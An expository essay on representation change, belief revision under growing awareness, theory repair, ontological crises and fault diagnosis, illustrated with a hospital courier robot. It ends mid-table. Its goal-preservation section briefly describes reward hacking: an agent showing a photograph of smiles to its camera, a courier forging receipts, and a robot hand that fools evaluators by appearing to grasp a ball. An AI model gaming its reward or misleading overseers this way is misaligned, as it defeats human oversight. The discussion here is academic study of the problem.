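In 1946 Max Black posed the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Counting squares doesn't settle it, because 62 squares remain and 31 dominoes cover exactly 62. A program given only which squares are adjacent has to place dominoes one at a time and backtrack when no more will fit. An intact board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, which gives a rough idea of how many arrangements the program may have to eliminate.

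Now color the squares as on an ordinary chessboard.

1. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and 30 of the other.
2. Adjacent squares have different colors, so every domino covers one of each.
3. The 31 dominoes would therefore cover 31 of each color, but the board has 32 and 30.

No covering exists, and the proof needs no search. The same test works when any two squares are missing. Dominoes can cover the rest only if the missing squares have different colors. In that case they always can, but proving this takes a separate argument, because equal counts alone don't guarantee a covering.

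The program could have defined color in its original vocabulary by numbering the rows and columns and calling a square white when its two numbers add up to an even number. Color therefore adds no information about the board, but defining it helps because each domino lowers the counts of uncovered white and black squares by one each, so the difference between them never changes.

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, the computer scientist Saul Amarel (1968) examined how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a program can solve it, as a step toward programs that choose their own formulations. One of his examples was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If a program tracks each person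 separately, there are 2⁷ = 128 states, because each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank. If it tracks only the boat and the number of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, of which 20 are safe. The counts are enough because the missionaries are interchangeable, and so are the cannibals. If only one of the missionaries could row, the program would also need to track which bank he was on.

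*In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, examined how people find the color idea. Each participant got one of four versions of the board without its corners. The squares were blank, colored, labeled "black" and "pink", or labeled "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the problem about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. People expect a chessboard to have two colors, so they easily overlook them. The words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected there, so they draw attention to how the squares alternate.

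Kaplan and Simon concluded that successful solvers look for invariants, features that stay the same across failed attempts. For example, whenever a solver has placed 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same color. Solvers can therefore use failed attempts to find a better representation, as long as they examine them instead of just starting again. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts solved the problem better than other people but had a weaker "Aha!" experience, presumably because they had less to restructure.

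A solver looks for a new representation when its search is going badly. A good one is easy to recognize because it replaces the search with a proof that anyone can check. The courier might benefit from this kind of reformulation if it had hundreds of corridors to search and could group them by floor. But it can't get a term for custody by rearranging the terms it has, because no combination of floors, doors and lifts defines "a technician signed for the sample".

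### Splitting a word that has two meanings

Bundy and Mitrovic's reformation algorithm changes the language of a theory that leads to wrong conclusions. *ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories* (Li, Bundy and Smaill, 2018) combines reformation with abduction, which adds a statement that would explain an observation, and belief revision, which here deletes statements. ABC stands for abduction, belief revision and conceptual change, and reformation makes the conceptual changes.

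Their example is a theory about a swan named Bruce. The arrow means "implies".

1. German(x) ⇒ European(x)
2. European(x) and Swan(x) ⇒ White(x)
3. German(Bruce)
4. Swan(Bruce)

The theory implies that Bruce is white, but the user has seen that Bruce is black. The user gives the system two lists, one of conclusions that should follow from the theory (Bruce is black) and one of conclusions that should not (Bruce is white). The system then looks for a proof of each conclusion. It has to block any proof of an unwanted conclusion and make a proof possible for any wanted conclusion that lacks one.

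A proof is a chain of matches between expressions. Two expressions match if they have the same predicate and the same number of arguments (the items in brackets), and if filling in the variables can make those arguments identical. To show that Bruce is white by statement 2, the system needs "European(Bruce)", which matches the conclusion of statement 1 when x is Bruce. That requires "German(Bruce)", which matches statement 3, and "Swan(Bruce)" matches statement 4. Breaking any one match blocks the proof, so the system can list the ways of breaking each match in the chain.

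| Repair | Technique | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Swan(Bruce)" | Belief revision | Bruce is some other kind of bird |
| Rename "European" in statement 1 only | Reformation | Being German no longer makes a swan European in the sense that statement 2 uses |
| Add a second argument to "European" | Reformation | There are two ways of being European, and only one makes a swan white |

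For the last repair, the system invents two constants, Dummy1 and DummyDefault, and rewrites the theory.

1. German(x, y) ⇒ European(x, y)
2. European(x, Dummy1) and Swan(x) ⇒ White(x)
3. German(Bruce, DummyDefault)
4. Swan(Bruce)

"German" has also gained an argument, because the logic requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions. To prove that Bruce is white, the system would now need "German(Bruce, Dummy1)", which statement 3 no longer matches. Abduction then adds "Black(Bruce)", and the theory agrees with both of the user's lists.

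A person can read Dummy1 as "by variety" and DummyDefault as "by residence". On that reading, swans of the European variety are white, and Bruce merely lives in Germany. Adding an argument keeps all four statements and makes them more precise, whereas deleting a statement would have left every word with its old meaning and lost a fact about Bruce. The system assigns no meaning to the two constants, and Li and colleagues leave that to future work.

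The courier can be wrong about delivery in the same way. Suppose it has a rule that anything on the lab counter is in the lab, and another that any sample in the lab is delivered. Sample 7 is on the counter, so the courier concludes that sample 7 is delivered. After the custody rule takes effect, a supervisor adds "sample 7 is delivered" to the list of unwanted conclusions. Deleting "sample 7 is on the counter" would block the proof, but that statement is true. Adding an argument to "in the lab" distinguishes two ways of being there, which the supervisor could read as "received by a technician" and "left unattended".

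After this repair, samples that a technician did receive would also stop counting as delivered, because the system gives every other stored fact the same default constant as sample 7. If the supervisor has listed one of those samples as delivered, the system detects a new fault and keeps repairing. Otherwise it stops, and the courier's records are wrong about all of them.

This method generates candidate repairs easily because it works through the proof mechanically, but choosing among them is hard. Li and colleagues require a repaired theory to agree with both lists and to contain no more statements than the original theory and the list of wanted conclusions combined, but many repairs meet these requirements. Urbonas, Bundy and colleagues, in *The Use of Max-Sat for Optimal Choice of Automated Theory Repairs*, describe this overproduction as a problem and keep only a Pareto front, the repairs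 that no other repair beats on one criterion without losing on another. Li and colleagues also proposed ranking repairs by entrenchment, which would bring back the question of where the ordering comes from. They had tried the system on only six faulty theories and had yet to compare its repairs with ones that people had chosen.

### Making room for a new possibility

Splitting one term into several changes what follows from an agent's beliefs. If the agent assigns probabilities to its beliefs, it also has to decide how likely each new possibility is and what to do with its old probabilities.

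Suppose the late courier considers only two causes for its delay. It gives probability 2/3 to a broken lift and 1/3 to a crowded corridor. It then learns that surgical teams can reserve a lift, which had never been among its possibilities. Conditioning can't give this new possibility a probability. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed, requires the courier to keep the ratio between its old probabilities. Write P for the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ for those after it. Then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

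P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the new possibility receives probability ε, the courier therefore multiplies each old probability by 1 − ε.

| Cause of the delay | Before | After, if ε = 0.1 | After, if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lift | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Crowded corridor | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reserved lift | None | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A broken lift remains twice as likely as a crowded corridor in every column. If the courier later rules out a reservation, ordinary conditioning returns its probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, which explains the rule's name. The rule does not determine ε.

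In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state specifies what outcome each available action would have, so two actions and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. This is called expansion. If the agent instead discovers a third action, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new action would lead to. This is called refinement, and here the rule applies to the combined probability of the states that an old state has split into.

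The central assumption for expansion is that discovering new states shouldn't change an agent's preference between two options that have the same results as each other in all of those states. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its attitude to known risks doesn't change. They prove that an agent satisfies these assumptions exactly when it keeps the old ratios. They admit that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new states, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't tell an agent what probabilities to start with either. That reply is fair for a theory of consistent choice, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether the courier should wait for the lift, since the answer may depend on whether ε is 0.1 or 0.4.

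### Can a new idea change the old ratios?

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to a comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend points out that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had never considered. The person now thinks an affair is less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the old possibilities has changed, and the change seems rational.

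Their example of refinement involves a cinema that is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. A prospective viewer realizes that the language of a film can be easy or difficult. The viewer knows that the owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the viewer at first considered the two genres equally likely. The viewer now gives probability 0.8 to easy language, and gives a thriller probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller is then

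0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

so the ratio of thriller to comedy rises from 1 to about 1.8. (These numbers are invented.)

Steele and Stefánsson consider several ways to rescue the rule. A defender could say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the person has thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. But if any new idea can turn old propositions into different ones, the rule no longer restricts anything. A defender could also say that the viewer reasoned badly and should have expected a thriller from such an owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the viewer could not have made that inference before thinking of language difficulty, which is a necessary step in it.

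One way to defend the rule is to split the change into two steps. The agent first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the ratios between its existing probabilities, then revises its probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson object that no new evidence arrives to justify the second step. Also, if the second step can change any ratio, the rule applies only to an intermediate set of probabilities that the agent never acts on.

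Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker principle, under which the agent's new probabilities, conditional on the old possibilities being the only ones, should equal its old probabilities. For refinement, this is equivalent to the original rule, so the cinema example refutes it too. For expansion, they leave open whether an agent could rationally violate it. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs a new idea affects from those it doesn't. When the idea is irrelevant to a comparison, they accept that the ratio should stay the same.

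In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), Anna Mahtani found a problem that remains even when the new idea gives no evidence about which old possibility is true. Mahtani compares two cases. In one, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of. It then occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone about to toss a fair coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. In the table, the new possibility has a probability of 0.2 in both cases.

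| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The guest should keep the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob, and let the probability that the singer is a tenant rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The person with the coin should keep the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails, and let the probability of a lion fall. The two cases have the same logical form, so no rule based only on form can give the right answer in both. Mahtani explains the difference by arguing that people have attitudes even to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest who knows the flat well would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised.

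Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends the ratio rule by adding a step before it. The agent first works out which old propositions correspond to which new ones, then applies the rule. This handles Mahtani's cases, but Roussos leaves the choice of correspondence to the agent, advising it to disturb its earlier reasoning as little as possible. The person with the coin can choose correctly because they know that the coin's fairness concerns its two sides, whatever picture is on them. A robot would need similar knowledge of how its possibilities arise.

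Pettigrew (2024), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, concludes that rationality restricts responses to new ideas much less than responses to new evidence. Suppose someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. On learning that there are two kinds of liberal, this person could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, since that is how they would have started if they had known. "Liberal" then has probability 1/2 and "conservative" 1/4, although the two began equal. Pettigrew also applies six arguments for conditioning on new evidence to new possibilities. Depending on the argument, the result is no constraint, a modest one or an implausibly strict one.

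### Reserving probability for the unknown

An agent could avoid the problem by setting some probability aside for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all. In an example from Schipper (2025), *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, an agent drawing a ball from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some unknown color with probability 1/4. When a green ball turns up, the agent divides the unknown color's 1/4 between green and colors it still doesn't know, and leaves red and blue as they were. The catch-all limits how much probability the new possibility can receive, which reverse Bayesianism by itself does not do.

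Steele and Stefánsson object that "everything else" has a definite meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which the agent by assumption can't describe. Others object that there is no principled way to assign a probability to a catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects these arguments, holding that orthodox Bayesian theory can treat every new idea as a finer division of possibilities that were there from the start. For a robot, the source of the 1/4 matters more than this dispute. A hospital could estimate it from the share of past delays whose causes nobody had listed, provided that its lists and the causes of delay stay much the same.

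An agent might also respond to a surprise by trusting its old probabilities less. Schipper shows that even a little doubt can have a large effect. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident in one set of probabilities and 10 percent confident in another, and always acts on the set it trusts most. When it becomes aware of a new term, it divides its confidence in the first set equally among ten possible extensions, giving 9 percent to each. The second set has only one extension, which keeps the full 10 percent. The agent therefore switches to the second set, even though every extension keeps the old ratios. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also relax the rule, by letting an agent that discovers a new outcome eliminate states it had considered possible.

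AGM's fixed vocabulary leaves a similar gap. Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, points out that a sentence can give someone a new idea even if it carries no information. "You have cuppacupitis or you do not" names an invented disease and is true whatever the facts are. But a patient who believed that a cold caused every symptom, having never heard of another illness, may give up that belief after hearing the sentence. In AGM, revising consistent beliefs by such a sentence changes nothing. Schipper keeps conditions like AGM's for beliefs and adds separate ones for awareness. A supervisor could likewise introduce the courier to custody by saying that a sample either has an unbroken chain of custody or does not, if the courier had some way to interpret the phrase.

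### Where new terms come from

All these rules for probabilities apply after the agent has acquired a new possibility. Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz studied an earlier stage in *MacGyver Problems* (2018), named after a television hero who improvises tools. A MacGyver problem is one that an agent can't solve with its current model but could solve if it discovered the right addition, such as a new use for an object. For example, a courier whose cool pack has run out might be unable to reach a refrigerator but be next to a kitchen that has a bag of frozen peas. If its vocabulary describes peas only as food, it can't state a plan that keeps the sample cold until it adds a term for things that cool whatever they touch.

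The agent looks for new terms here when its planner can't find any plan. That failure could also mean that the goal is impossible, as with the chessboard. In a MacGyver problem the new term makes a solution possible, whereas on the chessboard it lets the agent prove that there is none. An agent that has only failed to find a plan can't tell in advance whether it will find a solution or a proof that none exists, so it has to decide how long to keep looking.

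Systems from 2025 use vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, to suggest new predicates. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a robot has a set of skills, such as picking up an object, and needs to know when each one will work. The model receives two images, each taken before an attempt, and proposes one new predicate to better describe a skill's preconditions. If the robot picked up a cup when its gripper was open but failed when it was closed, the model might suggest "gripper is open". The prompt lists existing and rejected predicates so that the model doesn't repeat them. The prompt also rules out predicates that an image can't confirm, such as whether an object is graspable.

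*ExoPredicator* (2025) has a vision-language model study a whole successful run and propose a small set of predicates that could be useful for planning. The prompt rules out predicates that only combine others with "and", "or" or "not", or that only describe an object's position. The system then chooses a subset using an approximate planning score, which is higher if the subset lets the planner find, with less computation, plans similar to the successful demonstrations.

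In these methods, the model proposes each predicate with a meaning in ordinary language, which addresses a weakness of reformation. The methods also test proposals by their usefulness, as Amarel's comparison of representations suggests they should. But the tests favor terms that explain why a skill failed or make a known kind of success easier to plan, and a term for custody may do neither.

Custody is especially difficult for a system that relies on images. Photographs of two samples on a technician's bench can be identical even though one sample was left unattended for ten minutes on the way. Whether the chain of custody is unbroken depends on the sample's history, but the courier's states describe only the present. A designer can work around this by adding fluents that record the relevant part of that history.

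| Addition to the courier's model | Details |
|---|---|
| New fluents | Custody unbroken, technician present, technician has signed |
| New action: hand to technician | Requires "on lab floor", "door open", "carrying sample" and "technician present", makes "sample in Lab 2" and "technician has signed" true and "carrying sample" false |
| Changed action: leave on counter (the old "hand over") | Now also makes "custody unbroken" false |

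"Custody unbroken" is true when the courier collects the sample. Once it becomes false, no action can make it true again. The planner can now represent the difference between a proper handover and an abandoned sample.

If *ExoPredicator*'s method had only recordings of couriers leaving samples on the counter, it would have no basis for selecting these terms, because the planner can reproduce those runs without them. Recordings in which a porter waits for a technician and gets a signature would be more useful, since a planner without the new terms would leave out the wait and the signature. Even then, a system could learn to collect a signature without learning that someone must watch the sample for the whole trip. To learn that, it would need examples of samples the hospital had rejected because of a gap in the record, or someone to explain the rule.

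## Carrying goals over into a new vocabulary

Before change E, a sample on an unattended lab counter satisfied the courier robot's goal, "sample in Lab 2". Once the robot has terms for custody, it can distinguish that sample from one a technician has signed for. Its goal doesn't include this distinction, so it is unclear whether the unattended sample still counts as delivered.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. In a more severe example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

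*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) describes the task as connecting goals to a new ontology so that they keep the same effect. Translating a goal in this way differs from choosing a new one, though the robot's old model is the same in both of the following cases. If the hospital used to accept samples on the counter and has now changed its policy, the robot needs a new goal, which no translation of the old one can provide. If the hospital always wanted samples that a court would accept, and the designer wrote "sample in Lab 2" as shorthand, a good translation would exclude the counter.

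### De Blanc's mapping

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of states. The agent takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the resulting state. The old and new models must share the same actions and observations. Let T₀ˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action x in the old model and A₀ the matrix of observation probabilities, with T₁ˣ and A₁ their counterparts in the new model. A utility function U gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is.

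1. Choose a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states.
2. Choose a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it an inverse, though it need not be an exact one.
3. Use each model to predict the other. For example, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a new state into old terms, applies the old rule for action x, and translates the result back.
4. Adjust both maps until these predictions are as accurate as possible.
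5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

The measure of inaccuracy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), which de Blanc adds up over the columns of each matrix. If P is certain of an outcome that has probability q under Q, the divergence is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 when q is 1 and 1 when q is ½. The method minimizes

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

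where the sum covers all actions. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula has an extra map in each that makes the matrix sizes incompatible.)

### From two states to three

Suppose the courier has always been able to lower a sample onto the counter or hold it out for a technician to take. It also has a sensor that detects whether its tray is full. Its old model has two states, "undelivered" (tray full) and "delivered" (tray empty), and either movement leads to "delivered". The new model has three states.

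| New state | After lowering | After holding out | Tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| In tray | On counter | With technician | Full |
| On counter | On counter | On counter | Empty |
| With technician | With technician | With technician | Empty |

The best φ maps "in tray" to "undelivered" and both other states to "delivered". The best φ⁻¹ maps "undelivered" to "in tray" and splits "delivered" evenly between "on counter" and "with technician".

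With these maps, the new model predicts the old one perfectly, and both models predict the same observations, so three of the four kinds of term are zero. The old model predicts the new one less well. There are six predictions to make, one for each movement in each state, and every time the old model predicts only "delivered". Translated back, this is an even chance of "on counter" or "with technician", which costs one bit. The total is therefore 6 bits. If φ⁻¹ instead gave "on counter" a probability of q, the total would be

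−3 log₂ q − 3 log₂(1 − q)

which is about 10.4 bits at q = 0.9 and lowest at q = ½. No other pair of maps does as well.

If the old utilities were 0 for "undelivered" and 1 for "delivered", the new ones are 0 for "in tray" and 1 for both other states. The robot will therefore leave samples on the counter whenever that is quicker. This translation is faithful if the hospital used to accept such samples, but not if "delivered" meant something stricter. The method can't distinguish these cases, because the quantity it minimizes depends only on the models' predictions, not on the utility function.

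The result also depends on what the robot can sense, even if the hospital's wishes stay the same. Suppose that, instead of detecting a full tray, the robot detects whether the lab has issued a receipt. The old model predicts a receipt for every delivered sample, while the new one predicts a receipt only when a technician has the sample. The best φ now maps "on counter" to "delivered" with a probability of about 0.61, so abandoning a sample has a utility of about 0.61. The missing receipt is evidence that the sample is undelivered, but under the old rules, lowering a sample delivers it.

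### De Blanc's test, and maps that fit equally well

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle location almost equally between the two old interior ones. As desired, the right end kept its utility of 1 and every other location had 0.

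This was an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If its goal had been the third of the four locations, the same map would have given the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. However, the middle location comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

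The program also found several local optima, maps that no small adjustment could improve. A more powerful search could find the best of these, but it couldn't choose between maps that tie. Suppose a robot's only action is to flip a switch that moves a sample from Lab 1 to Lab 2 or back, and it can't see where the sample is. If its new model has the same structure, it can match each lab with itself or with the other one, and both maps score a perfect 0. The second map turns the goal "sample in Lab 2" into "sample in Lab 1". The names of the labs would show which map is right, but de Blanc requires the map to ignore how the states are labeled.

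Robotics researchers have had the same difficulty matching robots with different bodies. In *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) learn a map between two robots from separate recordings of each. They require matched actions to have matched results, and one robot can then use the other's policy. In *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out that if each robot has made two trips of equal length, a map that pairs the trips incorrectly can still have zero error.

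They remedy this by adding some labeled examples. In one experiment, they transferred a policy between two-legged and three-legged versions of a simulated running robot. Matching single steps gave a score of 659. Adding 1,000 pairs labeled only with how similar the two robots' positions along the track were raised it to 1,285. Also matching five steps at a time raised it to 1,455, still far below the reference policy's 4,381. These experiments transfer behavior rather than goals, but a designer could similarly help the courier by labeling a few samples as delivered or not delivered, including at least one that was abandoned.

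### When a concept is guaranteed to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to work out a given concept, whatever terms that model uses. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two observable things, and that each agent has hidden variables, called latents, that fully explain why the two are related.

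For example, the two things could be a sample tube's seal and the lab's logbook. Under these assumptions, custody is guaranteed to translate if and only if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: for an agent that knows whether custody is unbroken, the seal provides no further information about the logbook.
- Redundancy: either the seal or the logbook is enough to tell whether custody is unbroken.

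The other agent's latents must account for everything the seal and the logbook have in common. That includes custody, since either one reveals it, so those latents must determine custody. Redundancy is necessary because the other agent could use the logbook as its latent, and custody would then translate only if the logbook alone revealed it. The same goes for the seal. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that meets both conditions a natural latent, and they prove that the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions do. Temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas in equilibrium, because any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same reading.

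The theorem would help a designer choose goals that are likely to survive a change of model, but natural latents don't always exist. If only the logbook records custody, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation. It also wouldn't apply to the courier's old model, which makes no predictions about seals or logbooks. Even when the theorem guarantees a translation, the agents still have to find it.

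### Other ways to preserve a goal

A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of observations, which stay the same when the model changes. The courier's goal might be to receive as many receipts as possible. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that is rewarded for seeing smiling faces and puts a photograph of them in front of its camera. A capable courier might likewise forge receipts.

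The designer could instead keep the old vocabulary and allow only models stated in it. *Ontology identification* considers this approach with an imaginary agent that wants to make diamonds, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it observes quantum effects, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating them. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

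*Savage's theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) derives a rule for utilities from assumptions about choice. When an agent's awareness changes, the utilities of unaffected outcomes change only by an affine transformation, which multiplies them all by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. This preserves the agent's preferences among those outcomes. The rule doesn't determine the utility of an affected outcome, such as "delivered" after it has been split into two outcomes.

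Another approach is to infer the goal from the designer's judgments. The obvious danger is that the person judging may misunderstand what happened. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. They assume that people judge behavior by its features, and that a rating is the sum

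rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

Suppose a supervisor watches the courier through a camera and assumes that a technician has received every sample in the lab. A rating of 10 could then mean that being in the lab is worth 10 and being received is worth nothing, or the reverse. An abandoned sample is worth 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. The supervisor could resolve this by rating one sample they know is abandoned. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations linearly cover all the combinations of features that can occur. But the method requires a model of those beliefs, and they acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They suggest building an approximate model from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave this for others to test.

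The courier could also ask its designer about unclear translations, but it would need to recognize them. In the tray sensor example, φ maps "on counter" to "delivered" with certainty, so a robot that asked only when φ was uncertain would not ask. It could instead ask whenever φ⁻¹ splits an old state in two, but then it would also ask whether the left and right halves of the counter both count. *Ontology identification* notes that a change of model can also affect the agent's concept of the people it should ask. An agent that identifies its programmers as things made of carbon atoms may not find them in a quantum model.

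The designer may not have an answer ready either. Once the diamond maker learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Its old goal doesn't settle this, and *Ontology identification* argues that the decision is partly about what to value. If the courier's designer never considered unattended samples, answering the robot's question means choosing a new goal.

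## Finding out which part of the model is wrong

Every method so far starts after someone has determined what kind of change took place. AGM revises beliefs, model repair edits rules, and theories of intention replace goals. A courier robot outside a shut lab door doesn't know which of these methods it needs. The earlier account of rule repair assumed that the robot's badge worked. Without that assumption, the shut door has several possible explanations, which together involve all four parts of the agent model.

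- The door opened, but the robot's door sensor is stuck and still reports it as shut.
- The robot's badge has expired.
- The door now needs a code as well as a badge.
- The ward has withdrawn its order. (Suppose the lab keeps its delivery door locked unless it expects a sample.)
- A chemical spill has sealed the lab, and the robot has no term for spills or sealed rooms.

### Weighing the explanations

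The robot can compare the first four hypotheses with Bayesian conditioning. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The priors below are invented.

If nothing is wrong, the robot will certainly see an open door after swiping, so one failed swipe has likelihood 0. Under each of the other four hypotheses in the table, it has likelihood 1. A nurse then lends the robot another badge, and the door still looks shut after a second swipe. This result is certain if the sensor is stuck, there is a new code or the order has been withdrawn. If the robot's own badge has expired, the second swipe fails only if the nurse's badge has expired too. We assign that a probability of 0.1, because the hospital issues badges in batches.

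| Hypothesis | Part of the model | Before | After one failed swipe | After a second, with another badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | None | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| The sensor is stuck | Beliefs | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The robot's badge has expired | Beliefs | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The door needs a code | Rules | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The ward has withdrawn its order | Goals | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

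After one swipe, the robot should suspect its badge, and after a second it should suspect that nobody wants the sample any more. The stuck sensor and the new code remain equally likely throughout because they make the same predictions about swiping, so borrowing more badges would not help the robot tell them apart.

The spill isn't in the table because it has no likelihood. A designer could set aside a prior of 0.05 for "something else", taken from "nothing is wrong". To update it, the robot needs the probability L that both swipes would fail if something else were the cause. The four listed faults contribute a total of 0.055 after two swipes, so the new probability of "something else" would be

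0.05L / (0.055 + 0.05L)

This is 0 if L is 0, and 0.48 if L is 1. The robot has no basis for choosing between these values, because "something else" includes a spill, which would keep the door shut, and a flooded car park, which would not.

Leaving out "something else" is worse, because all the probability is then divided among the listed hypotheses. Suppose the ward confirms its order and a technician finds nothing wrong with the sensor or the badges. The robot then becomes certain that the door needs a code, even if the real cause is a spill.

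### Diagnosis without probabilities

In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a theory of diagnosis that uses neither priors nor likelihoods. Reiter designed it for machines such as electronic circuits, and it starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works. The courier can treat its assumptions about the door like components.

- S: the sensor reports correctly.
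- B: the robot's badge is valid.
- N: the nurse's badge is valid.
- O: the lab expects the sample.
- R: when the lab expects a sample, swiping a valid badge opens the door.

The first step is to find the conflict sets, which are sets of assumptions that can't all be true given what the robot has observed. If S, B, O and R were all true, the robot would have seen the door open after its first swipe, so {S, B, O, R} is a conflict set. The second swipe gives {S, N, O, R}.

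The second step is to find the minimal hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if no member can be left out. After one swipe, the minimal hitting sets are {S}, {B}, {O} and {R}. After two, {B, N} replaces {B}. Each minimal hitting set is a diagnosis, meaning that the observations make sense if exactly those assumptions are false. The robot's badge alone no longer explains the evidence, which agrees with the sharp fall in its probability in the table. As with de Kleer's nogoods, the robot can gather more evidence before choosing between the diagnoses.

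Reiter's method can find a fault that nobody has described. If a spill has sealed the lab, the robot's door rule, R, is false because a valid badge no longer opens the door. The robot can suspect R without having a term for spills, but it needs one to work out the correct rule.

Reiter's basic method is slow to rule out possible faults because it has no description of how parts behave when they fail. Suppose the robot's badge opens the pharmacy door a minute later. This is good evidence that the badge works, but the method can't exclude the possibility that the badge is invalid and opens the door anyway. An engineer could add a rule that expired badges open nothing, but would then have to anticipate how things fail, which the basic method doesn't require.

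### Choosing a test

A robot with several candidates should look for an action whose result depends on which one is true. De Kleer and Williams's General Diagnosis Engine, also from 1987, combined conflict sets with probabilities and chose the measurement that it expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers all the hypotheses. After two failed swipes, the courier's entropy is about 1.69 bits. The value of a test is how far it should lower this on average. If each hypothesis determines the result of the test, that value is simply the entropy of the result.

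| Test | Result that would settle the matter | Probability | Expected reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
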